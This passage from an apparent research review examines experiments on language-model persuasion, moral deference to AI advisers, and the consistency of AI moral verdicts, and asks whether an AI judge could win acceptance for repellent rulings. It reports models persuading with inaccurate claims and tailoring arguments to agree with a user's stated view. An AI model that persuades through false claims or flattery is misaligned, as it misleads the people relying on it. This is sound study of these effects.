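The first three experiments covered ten positions on UK policy. Talking to a language model moved people's attitudes about 14 points further toward the position, on a 100-point scale, than a neutral conversation did. The debaters were about 6 points less persuasive than the models. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points, also about 6 points less than the models they competed against.

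The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they said. They wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to about the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a typical conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims correlated closely with the effect on attitudes.

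Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making things up. This counts against the hope that people respond to good reasons, although a person can reason well from a false claim that she can't check during a ten-minute chat. The study also can't show that the number of claims caused the persuasion, because the restricted models also differed from the others in speed and length.

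Hackenburg and colleagues report these effects as average shifts, which don't show how many people changed sides. People also probably give up a position on policy more easily than a verdict on incest. Someone who opposes a policy because she overestimates its cost can change her mind after seeing a few figures, without changing her moral views.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a language model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the model by 21.3 per cent. The finalists in the philosophers' argument contest had raised donations by about 11 per cent, but with different participants, charities and stakes.

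Most of the model's advantage over the canvassers came from donors giving larger amounts. The researchers had instructed it to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, a feature that also predicted success among the 90 written arguments. Hardly anyone is repelled by the idea that giving a few pence to Save the Children is good. The experiment didn't test Singer's counterintuitive claim that it is wrong not to give.

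### How long do the changes last?

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people kept about four-fifths of their shift toward utilitarianism after two weeks. Other conversations have had less lasting effects. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to exchange roughly six messages with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. The conversations raised support for those rights by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but much of that gain had disappeared a week later.

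The comparison with expert persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments answered the same questions as before, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of talking to a language model had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking to a human had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

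The changed verdicts on the dilemmas may have lasted better only because Lyu and colleagues checked after two weeks instead of several months. The subject could matter too. Someone who changes her mind about a policy will soon hear opposing views from friends and read them in newspapers, but few people will ever try to talk her out of an opinion about smothering a baby to save a cellar full of villagers. A repellent verdict on an imaginary case might therefore last longer than a political opinion.

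The charity experiment did test people again, about four and a half months after the conversations, by giving them a new £1 bonus and the same chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Neither the people who had talked to the model nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. If the conversations had convinced them that they had a duty to give, we would expect at least some of them to have given more the second time too.

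## Do people follow a language model's reasons or its say-so?

The utilitarian chatbot in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues gave people arguments, but it also made clear which answer it favoured. Someone who came to accept smothering the crying baby may have found the arguments convincing, assumed that a program with so much to say was probably right, or both. If people mostly follow a model's say-so, improving an argument for a repellent conclusion would do little to persuade them, and a fluent adviser could lead them to a bad verdict as easily as a good one.

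### Being convinced and deferring

Lewis (2020) discusses an example of moral deference. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong.

Suppose Ruth reaches the same verdict by reading Rachels's essay. She and Eleanor would give the same answer on a questionnaire. But if Eleanor learned that her friend was a poor judge of moral questions, she would lose her only reason for the belief. If Ruth learned the same about Rachels, she might want to check his facts about farms, but she could still find his moral premises plausible. Ruth can also work out what the argument implies about eggs or leather, while Eleanor would have to ask her friend again.

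People can be convinced by a reason and defer to whoever gives it at the same time. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a friend who tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike, then reminds you that you only want it for a flat, paved ride to work. You might change your mind partly because the reason is good and partly because you trust the friend.

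Researchers can try to separate the effect of a model's reasons from the effect of its say-so by changing one at a time. If people defer, the same words should persuade them more when they come from a more credible adviser. A recommendation with good reasons should persuade people more than the same recommendation without any if the reasons are what convince them.

### Is it wrong to defer about morality?

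*A plea for moral deference* notes that philosophers have called deferring to others about ethics "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Even some who defend the practice feel that something is wrong with it, though hardly anyone objects to asking a botanist about a plant.

Alison Hills objects in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that deference doesn't give us moral understanding, which requires grasping why an act is right or wrong. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this with Kant's view that we should act because of our duty, not merely in accordance with it. If Eleanor gives up meat because her friend told her to, she may be doing the right thing without responding to what makes it right. Hills and Sarah McGrath both argue, for this kind of reason, that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Other critics say that it stunts our moral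 growth or makes us inauthentic.

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, we are morally obliged to minimise our risk of doing wrong, so we are sometimes required to defer to a moral expert. If Eleanor's friend is much more likely than she is to be right about meat, it would be odd for Eleanor to risk harming animals just so that she can rely on her own reasoning.

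The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that it would have been better to learn a moral fact without deferring, but adds that deferring might still almost always be what we should do when working it out ourselves would be burdensome. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, agrees that testimony gives us at best knowledge, not understanding. But it doesn't follow that we would understand more if we ignored a reliable adviser.

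We can put rough numbers on Enoch's argument. Suppose a woman gets 70 per cent of a certain kind of yes-or-no moral question right, her adviser gets 90 per cent right, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the adviser is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

She should therefore usually accept the adviser's answer. If the adviser is also right 70 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.5 and she has no reason to prefer his answer to her own. If he is right only 60 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.39. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because the adviser is usually a peer, someone about as likely to be right as we are.

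So the case for deferring depends on some reason to think the adviser is reliable. Reliability is hard to establish in ethics because there is no agreed list of correct answers to check the advice against. Still, a sensible person should lose at least some confidence in an adviser who talks nonsense.

### Does it matter who gives the advice?

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It argued for the sacrifice or against it, depending on the wording and the occasion. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged either the switch case or the footbridge case. They credited the answer to ChatGPT in half the conditions and to a "moral advisor" in the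 other half.

People's verdicts followed the advice in both cases. In the footbridge dilemma, most people approved of the push after reading advice in favour of sacrifice, and most condemned it after reading advice against. This is one of the few results in this field in which a text seems to have led a majority to a repellent verdict.

Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference, although in the footbridge dilemma the advice may have been somewhat more effective when it was attributed to a moral advisor (p = 0.054). Eighty per cent of participants said they would have given the same verdict without any advice. But the verdicts they said they would have given leaned toward whichever advice they had read, so many participants must have been wrong about this. They estimated that only 67 per cent of other participants would have given the same verdict without advice.

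The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone read advice either for or against pushing, so we can't tell whether the advice in favour raised approval, the advice against lowered it, or both. The researchers also analysed only the 767 people (41 per cent) who could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who had given it. They had planned this, but it could still exaggerate the effect. Someone who condemned the push after skimming advice in favour of it might misremember the advice as agreeing with her, and the researchers would then have excluded her.

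Landes and colleagues studied everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. In Study 1, 189 British adults read six such dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice was always altruistic for some participants and always selfish for others. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from ChatGPT or from Frederick Shields, an invented philosopher with a PhD. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

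People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers, by about 13 points for one adviser and 15 for the other. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) but were not detectably more persuaded by him. But this is only weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive. We estimate from the published figures that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so one adviser could have been nearly twice as persuasive.

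Study 1 can isolate the effect of the adviser's label because the texts were identical. Everyone read a recommendation and reasons together, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the recommendation. No one answered without advice or before reading it, so the study also doesn't show which kind of advice had the effect.

Their Study 2 was a more severe test of deference. The researchers asked 490 people to help test a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants first judged several dilemmas, including either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and saw its advice on a third problem. The researchers had instructed it to give useful advice to half of the participants and advice that only looked useful to the rest. It advised one person who asked how to deal with lazy teammates to hold daily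 interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then saw the laptop or car dilemma again, with sensible advice from Study 1 attributed to AdviceAI, and gave a new answer.

Before they saw the final advice, people rated the useful AdviceAI at 38 and the absurd one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. This difference had no detectable effect on how far they followed the advice. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who moved away from the advice and people who simply marked the slider differently the second time. The next table gives the net movement toward the advice, which we calculated from the published regression.

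| AdviceAI's earlier advice | Final advice | Net movement toward it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Altruistic | 6.2 |
| Useful | Selfish | 17.6 |
| Absurd | Altruistic | 11.5 |
| Absurd | Selfish | 17.6 |

The average net movement was about 13 points. Random changes can't explain it, because the researchers randomly assigned the direction of the advice and the two groups moved in opposite directions. But the figure probably overstates how persuasive such advice usually is, since the researchers chose these two dilemmas partly because the advice had worked on them in Study 1.

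The result for AdviceAI's record is more certain than the result for the philosopher's label. Altruistic and selfish recommendations moved people about 24 points apart when AdviceAI's earlier advice had been useful, and 29 points apart when it had been absurd. Allowing for chance, a bad record could have narrowed the gap by about 5 points at most, and may have widened it.

People who had seen absurd advice still took AdviceAI's record into account. At the end, they rated AdviceAI well below the useful version and said they were less willing to follow it. But after reading one sensible answer, they raised their rating of its quality from −33 to about 1. They may have taken that answer as a sign that they could trust AdviceAI on this question at least. Study 2 therefore counts against the idea that people follow an adviser because of its record, but it doesn't show whether they were following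 the reasons in the final advice or just its recommendation.

### Does it matter whether the advice gives reasons?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested the footbridge dilemma again with 1,269 people and gave some of them advice without reasons. People were no more likely to follow the advice when it came with reasons. The same was true when the researchers credited the advice to a human moral advisor. They reported the results first in a preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), and then in *Justification optional* (2026).

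Landes and colleagues point out that the versions with reasons were also longer. If anything, this makes the result more surprising, since we might expect a longer answer to look better informed.

Study 3 by Landes and colleagues controlled for the length of the advice. After useful exchanges with AdviceAI, 663 people saw a recommendation to take the selfish option in a dilemma they had already judged. One group read the reasons from the earlier studies, such as what else the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read only the recommendation, which the researchers padded to a similar length by restating the facts of the dilemma. The third group read absurd reasons, including a claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200.

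The bare recommendation moved answers an average of 6.9 points toward the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. The difference between giving good reasons and giving none was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does.

But good reasons may have helped. We estimate from the published averages that they moved answers by about 10 points, 3 points more than the bare recommendation did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 7 points, so good reasons might have added nothing or might have doubled the recommendation's effect. To estimate the difference to within 2 points either way, the researchers would have needed about four times as many people in each group.

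The reasons weren't especially good, either. Participants in Study 1 rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100 across the six dilemmas, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice, so Study 3 compared no reasons with mediocre ones. People in the good-reasons group said more often that AdviceAI had given good reasons and made them rethink their answer, but these reports are a poor guide to what changed their minds.

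The absurd reasons had a clear effect compared with the bare recommendation, but answers moved in the opposite direction, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Perhaps people took the nonsense as a sign that AdviceAI had malfunctioned. Or they may have thought that if these were the best reasons for breaking a promise to an uncle, the case for breaking it was weak. In that second case, they would have been attending to the reasons. Because nobody in Study 3 answered the dilemma again without advice, we also don't know how much the answers would have changed on their own.

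### Why might a bare recommendation work?

A recommendation without reasons can still prompt people to think of some. "Sell the laptop for more money" more or less contains the argument for selling it, and the padded version also mentioned the $300. In the footbridge case, everyone already knows that pushing the man would save five lives. A person who reads that she should push may think about those five again, decide that they matter more than she had thought, and so be convinced by a reason the adviser didn't give her.

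This would also explain why written reasons added so little, since people would already have thought of them. The explanation is less plausible when the best argument is hard to think of. Few people who read "you should donate" would come up with the trachoma argument themselves. To test how much reasons add, researchers need an argument that depends on something people are unlikely to think of alone.

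Researchers could also compare an AI's recommendation with one that participants know a computer picked at random. Participants would have no reason to defer to a random choice, but it could still draw their attention to reasons for that option. If the random recommendation were as persuasive as the AI's, deference would be unlikely to explain the effect of either.

Landes and colleagues also told participants that they were helping to improve AdviceAI, so some may simply have wanted to please the researchers. That motive need not depend on the adviser's track record, whereas deference to the adviser normally should.

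That makes it harder to claim that people were deferring. People defer to a doctor because they think the doctor knows more than they do. The participants in Study 2 changed their views just as much in response to a chatbot that had prescribed interpretive dance. If they were deferring, Enoch's defence of deference doesn't apply, because they had little reason to think that AdviceAI was more reliable than they were.

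Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl suggest that people might take any advice, with or without reasons, as an easy escape from a dilemma. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reports some evidence for this from Japan. People who generally find decisions hard, and tend to reconsider them, were more likely to say that advice had changed their answer. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. But Ikeda identified these changes by asking people what they would have answered without the advice, and the American participants were bad at judging that.

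### Advice in favour of something repellent

Keeping a promise to your uncle and taking the extra $100 are both ordinary choices, so the everyday dilemmas can't show whether people would accept a verdict that disgusts them when the advice comes without reasons. Absurd reasons seem to have put people off a recommendation, and a shocking recommendation might put them off too.

Ikeda's experiment is more informative here because it includes people who judged the footbridge case without advice. Of these 111 people, 22.5 per cent approved of the push and 50.5 per cent of flipping the switch. Another 1,814 people each judged one of four cases after reading advice from GPT-4, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or an expert. Advice in either direction moved verdicts on the switch but had no detectable effect on verdicts on the footbridge.

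About 460 people received advice about the footbridge. By our calculation, that gave the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of roughly 14 percentage points between those advised to push and those advised not to. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, but it probably would have found one large enough to turn a minority into a majority, like the one Krügel and colleagues reported in the United States. The group without advice isn't an ideal comparison because its members took a separate survey a few weeks earlier and judged the switch case just before the footbridge.

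Ikeda's other cases suggest that people's resistance to advice about the footbridge was not only due to most of them already being on one side. In one case, people chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Ikeda picked this pair because only 21.6 per cent of people had chosen the man without advice, nearly the same as the share who approved of the push. Advice to choose the man raised the share who did. People seem to have been willing to join a minority on the choice of a surgeon but not on pushing someone off a bridge. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may have little effect on judgments driven by negative emotion, though he also wonders whether Japanese participants are especially resistant to this kind of persuasion.

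Wolff's doctoral dissertation reports four studies of advice from AI and human advisers. People were much less likely to keep their first answer when the advice opposed it, particularly if that answer was a utilitarian verdict on a sacrificial dilemma. It was apparently easier to talk people out of endorsing the sacrifice than into it.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found that advice from robots shifted choices about as effectively as advice from humans, but people often went back toward their original preferences when they received different advice. We would expect this if people had only taken the adviser's word, though people who had weighed the reasons might also change their minds again after hearing the other side.

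## Could an AI judge win acceptance for a verdict that at first repels?

An AI judge is a system that hears a moral case, gives a verdict and argues for it. Suppose one rules that a woman did nothing wrong when she pushed a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, killing him but saving five people. It argues that pushing him was morally the same as flipping a switch to divert the trolley from five people onto one, which most people accept. Tom has read the ruling and still thinks she is a murderer.

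He could come to accept the ruling in three ways. The argument might convince him that pushing was permissible. He might defer because he thinks the judge is more likely to be right than he is. Or he might acquiesce and let the woman go free without changing his mind about her.

The experiments give little reason to expect Tom to agree with the judge. Veil-of-ignorance reasoning did raise approval of the push, and the utilitarian chatbot built by Lyu and colleagues made people's verdicts more utilitarian across 20 dilemmas. But Ikeda found that advice from GPT-4 had no detectable effect on Japanese participants' verdicts about the footbridge. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a paper on how people and language models change each other's opinions in conversation, cites decades of research in which moral and identity-based beliefs resisted persuasion far more than weakly held attitudes did,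 and Tom's view of murder is about as firm as any moral belief people hold.

### Do people trust an adviser who recommends killing?

Tom is unlikely to defer to a judge he doesn't trust. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies of trust in moral advisers, with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 people judged two dilemmas and then read one adviser's advice on each. The two advisers were either both human or both AI. One recommended killing one person to save several, because the consequences would be better. In the other dilemma, the second adviser rejected the killing because killing people is just wrong. Participants rated each adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

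The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas in which the utilitarian advice is to help strangers instead of people close to you. In one, a man must choose between a charity that protects children abroad from malaria and a fundraiser for a child at his son's school who needs a guide dog.

The table gives participants' own verdicts, then says whether they trusted the utilitarian adviser more or less than the other one.

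| Dilemmas | Favoured the utilitarian option | Opposed it | Trust in the utilitarian adviser | Trust after allowing for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing as a side effect (study 1) | 70% | 18% | Higher | Lower |
| Killing as a means (study 1) | 42% | 46% | Lower | Lower |
| Killing as a means (study 2) | 45% | 47% | Lower | Lower |
| Helping strangers over people close to you (study 2) | 22% | 67% | Lower | No clear difference |

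In both studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice, but their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the advice. We calculate from the published statistics that agreement accounted for 17 to 28 per cent of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI accounted for 1 to 5 per cent.

These participants split almost evenly on killing as a means, so the counterintuitive conclusions for them were the ones about helping strangers. In those cases, Myers and Everett found no extra distrust of the utilitarian adviser once they allowed for disagreement. Their table casts some doubt on this, because it reports an F statistic of 74 with a p-value of 0.86, which can't both be right. If the finding holds, people distrust an adviser with a repellent verdict mainly because they think the verdict is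 wrong. That would be a problem for an AI judge, which needs Tom's trust most when he disagrees with it.

The more people agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser about other problems. This was less true of AI advisers, as if people thought an AI's good advice was a fluke.

More encouragingly for an AI judge, people were less surprised by utilitarian advice when it came from an AI, and in the second study, endorsing killing reduced trust in AI advisers less than in human ones. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could usefully raise options that a human would keep quiet about for fear of looking callous. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency when the stakes were high, particularly when it gave utilitarian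 advice. But people can consider a chatbot a capable moral agent and still think its advice is wrong.

Trust also depends on what people hear about the judge. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message saying that a model was biased against the reader's party cut the model's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Critics of an AI judge would surely make a similar accusation, and a ruling that seemed to excuse murder would make it easier to believe.

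Myers and Everett tested trust, not persuasion, and the advisers in their study gave only a sentence or so of justification. An AI judge that argued at length might win more acceptance.

### What do high ratings for moral advice show?

People often prefer moral advice from an AI model to advice from a human when they don't know who wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans, and the participants rated GPT-4's more highly. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to the style of the answers.

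Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

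These ratings don't show whether the advice ever contradicted a reader's intuitions or changed them. To find that out, researchers would need each reader's verdict before and after reading the advice. Contradiction may have been rare. In another study by the same team, people agreed with the model's moral assessments more often than with those of other humans, which suggests that its verdicts were close to majority opinion. And since agreement predicts trust so strongly, readers could rate a model's advice highly because it matched what they already thought.

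The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Someone who reads a dilemma quickly may struggle to accept an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. If so, this kind of contest penalises counterintuitive advice even when it is right, and winning it would not show that an adviser could defend such advice.

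Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 of Appiah's columns to test whether good advice overcomes distrust of AI. In a pilot, 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online rated GPT-4's advice about as useful as his. The main experiment randomly assigned 642 people to three groups:

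- People who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human expert to ChatGPT 72.6 per cent of the time.
- People who read both pieces of advice, with labels saying who wrote them, preferred Appiah's 53.2 per cent of the time.
- People who read both without labels preferred Appiah's 46.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers conclude that seeing the advice greatly reduces people's aversion to AI. But they asked the first group whom they would rather consult, and the other two groups which advice was more useful. Someone could find ChatGPT's answer more useful this time and still want a human next time, so the change of question may explain part of the fall from 72.6 to 53.2. The effect of the label is clearer, because the two groups who read the advice answered the same question. The label reduced preference for the AI's advice by only about seven percentage points.

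So Tom's distrust of machines is probably a minor obstacle, and a well-written ruling might overcome it. His disagreement with the verdict is a much bigger one.

### Could Tom go along with the ruling anyway?

People often obey court rulings they think are wrong, so obedience without agreement may be the easiest kind of acceptance for an AI judge to win. Similarly, in the meat experiments, a quarter of the students who pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day didn't agree that eating it is unethical. But the two cases are only loosely comparable, because avoiding this meat for a day is easy and doesn't let anyone go unpunished for a killing.

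No experiment has required people to live with an AI ruling that repels them. The nearest evidence comes from Myers and Everett, who asked participants how much they would blame someone for following moral advice. Participants blamed people more for following an AI than for following a human, and more for following advice to kill as a means than for following advice not to. An official who freed the woman on the AI judge's advice could therefore expect much of the blame. Bostyn and Roets (2017), whom Myers and Everett cite, also found that people conformed to majorities who gave deontological verdicts but not to majorities who gave consequentialist ones, so public pressure may help a utilitarian judge less than it helps the judge's opponents.

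Tom could also ask why this system should have authority over him. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate medical ethics. A professional ethicist judged a series of cases, and the program worked out a rule that fitted all those judgments. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the views of whoever had trained it. But ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks, so a patient who preferred a different ethicist would have a fair complaint.

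Tom can acquiesce without thinking the judge is right, but he needs some reason to treat its procedure as fair. At a minimum, he might expect the judge to give the same ruling whichever side spoke last.

### Would the judge rule the same way twice?

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant changes to a conversation affect models' moral verdicts. They turned 200 dilemmas into 48,000 simulated conversations with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each conversation, a scripted user described the dilemma, gave one consideration for the proposed act and one against it, and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored every final answer, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample of answers, its scores exactly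 matched those of human raters 86 per cent of the time.

| Irrelevant change | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The user also talks about the weather | No detectable effect on any model |
| The two considerations change places | Reversed in 13–22% of cases |
| The considerations arrive in two messages instead of one | Reversed in 10–24% of cases |
| The user says what he thinks he should do | Moved toward the user by 2–6.5% of the scale in three models, with no significant effect on Claude |

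No model passed every test. All four tended to favor whichever consideration came last, but the order made a significant difference only when the considerations arrived in separate messages.

The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, so a slight nudge may often have been enough to change the answer. They ran each conversation only once, so some of the reversals may have been random. Human judgments aren't very steady either. About 14 per cent of the British ratings of sacrificial dilemmas crossed the midpoint of the scale within a week or so, and the order of the cases swayed professional philosophers.

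Even so, unsteadiness limits how reliable a judge can be. Suppose a moral question has one right answer, yes or no. If a judge answers yes when it hears the considerations in one order and no when it hears them in the other, one of those answers is wrong. When this happens in a fraction f of cases, and each order is equally likely:

maximum accuracy = 1 − f/2

A judge with a reversal rate of 13 per cent can be right at most 93.5 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 22 per cent at most 89 per cent, even if it is right about everything else. The limit is the same whether the reversals are systematic or random.

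Tom, let's say, is 95 per cent sure that pushing the man was wrong. If the judge is right 89 per cent of the time, its errors are as likely in one direction as the other, and they have nothing to do with Tom's own, then after the ruling his credence that pushing was permissible should be:

(0.05 × 0.89) / (0.05 × 0.89 + 0.95 × 0.11) ≈ 0.30

So he should take the ruling seriously but still think it is probably wrong. Under these assumptions, he should side with the judge only if its accuracy is higher than his confidence in his own view. If a debunking argument cut that confidence to 80 per cent, the same ruling would raise his credence in the judge's verdict to about 67 per cent, and he should then side with the judge.

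People also seem to care about consistency. In their last study, Myers and Everett described four advisers to 377 people. The advisers judged whether a man should kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing five others. One adviser always approved of the killing and one never did. A third changed its advice when the number saved rose from five to a thousand, and a fourth when the killer was a woman instead of a man. Participants trusted the fourth adviser least, even though they disagreed more often with the one that always approved.

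Running every case in both orders, and withholding a verdict when the answers differ, would remove one source of inconsistency. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one, since an adviser that always says no is perfectly consistent. A consistent judge can also rule differently after an upgrade. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Someone the older version had condemned could reasonably ask whether the change reflected better moral reasoning or different training.

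None of this refutes the argument in the ruling. If Tom can follow the argument and check its premises himself, it doesn't matter that an unsteady machine wrote it. The unsteadiness does give him less reason to defer to the judge, which matters if he finds the argument unconvincing or can't follow it.

However, models can adapt their arguments as well as their verdicts to the user. Tennant and colleagues found that models used more language rationalising the user's view when the user had stated one. Tom would learn little from a polished case for the push if the same model would have written an equally polished case against it for someone else.

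### When one system can argue either side

The main objection to treating acceptance as a sign that the judge is right is that, if a system can win acceptance for either verdict, winning it for one is no evidence for that verdict. Krügel and colleagues called ChatGPT's arguments for and against the sacrifice well phrased but not particularly deep, yet readers' verdicts followed whichever argument they saw. Lyu and colleagues moved people in opposite directions by giving the same model different instructions.

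We can put this in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds that the verdict is right = old odds × P(people accept it if it is right) / P(people accept it if it is wrong)

If a system persuades 60 per cent of its audience whether its verdict is right or wrong, the audience's acceptance shouldn't change anyone's mind. If it persuades 60 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, acceptance doubles the odds that the verdict is right. An outsider who gave the verdict a 5 per cent chance of being right should then give it about 10 per cent.

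The experiments show that models can persuade people in both directions. They can't determine the fraction, because nobody knows which of the moral verdicts were right, so the success rates of right and wrong ones can't be compared. The objection also applies to people. A good barrister can argue for either side, and we still think trials are worth holding, though we insist that the jury hear both barristers.

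### Letting people hear the best opposing case

An AI judge could adopt the same rule and publish the strongest case against its own verdict. If the same system argued both sides equally well, neither case should have much advantage in eloquence, and the audience's judgment would depend more on the reasons.

In the classes on meat, teaching assistants presented considerations on both sides, and students still moved toward the view that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. This suggests that people can be moved toward a counterintuitive conclusion even when they hear the case against it. But the assigned essay argued for only one side, and the conclusion was much milder than the push.

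A fair hearing might leave people's views of the push where they started. If the case in favour doubles Tom's odds that pushing was permissible and the case against halves them, he is back at 5 per cent. In the military field study, people who received conflicting advice often went back toward their original preferences. A fair hearing is therefore a good safeguard against being talked into things. It would also make acceptance rarer, though more informative if it did occur.

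A separate system, instructed to win, should write the opposing case, because a judge that had already ruled might write a weak one. Readers should also see both cases together. Tennant and colleagues found that models given considerations separately favour whichever comes last, and human readers may have biases of their own.

Even a fair contest can favour the wrong side, because some truths are harder to argue for than their opposites. "Five lives are worth more than one" takes a few words, but a good explanation of why we must not use a man's body to save them might take a book.

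### Checking the judge's record

We trust a weather forecaster who has usually been right. We can't check an AI judge against the footbridge case, because people don't agree on the answer, but we can check it against moral questions that once divided people and no longer do. Most societies once accepted slavery, for example, and hardly anyone now defends it. If a judge reliably reached the later view on questions like this, we would have some reason to trust it when it disagrees with us.

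Today's models can't simply take this test, because their training data contains the answers. A model that condemns slavery may only be repeating what nearly every modern author says. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before people came to agree on the answer.

The record would also have to be long. A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time, which only matches Tom's confidence, has a 5 per cent chance of getting 59 independent questions right in a row. To show at the usual level of statistical confidence that a judge was more than 95 per cent accurate, we would need at least 59 settled questions and no mistakes. Moral history probably doesn't contain that many, and they wouldn't be independent, since the arguments against slavery also helped to discredit other kinds of subjection.

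The test should include repellent ideas that turned out to deserve rejection. Many educated people in the early twentieth century supported compulsory sterilisation, and some argued that reason required it and that only squeamishness held people back. A judge that always sided with reformers would have correctly opposed slavery, but it would also have endorsed compulsory sterilisation.

People may come to agree with a verdict because it suits them or because they all consult the same adviser, so later agreement doesn't prove the verdict true. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* points out that a model may adopt its users' moral leanings and then reinforce them through its advice. If most people took moral advice from one system, future agreement with its verdicts would partly reflect its influence.

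A good track record might not persuade Tom anyway, since Landes and colleagues found that a chatbot's track record had no detectable effect on how much people followed its advice.

### Are true conclusions easier to defend under questioning?

With enough questions, a good cross-examiner can often tell a lying witness from an honest one, because the liar has to keep a made-up story straight rather than just remember what happened. Perhaps questioning would expose a false moral conclusion in the same way, by forcing its defender to accept one absurdity after another to stay consistent.

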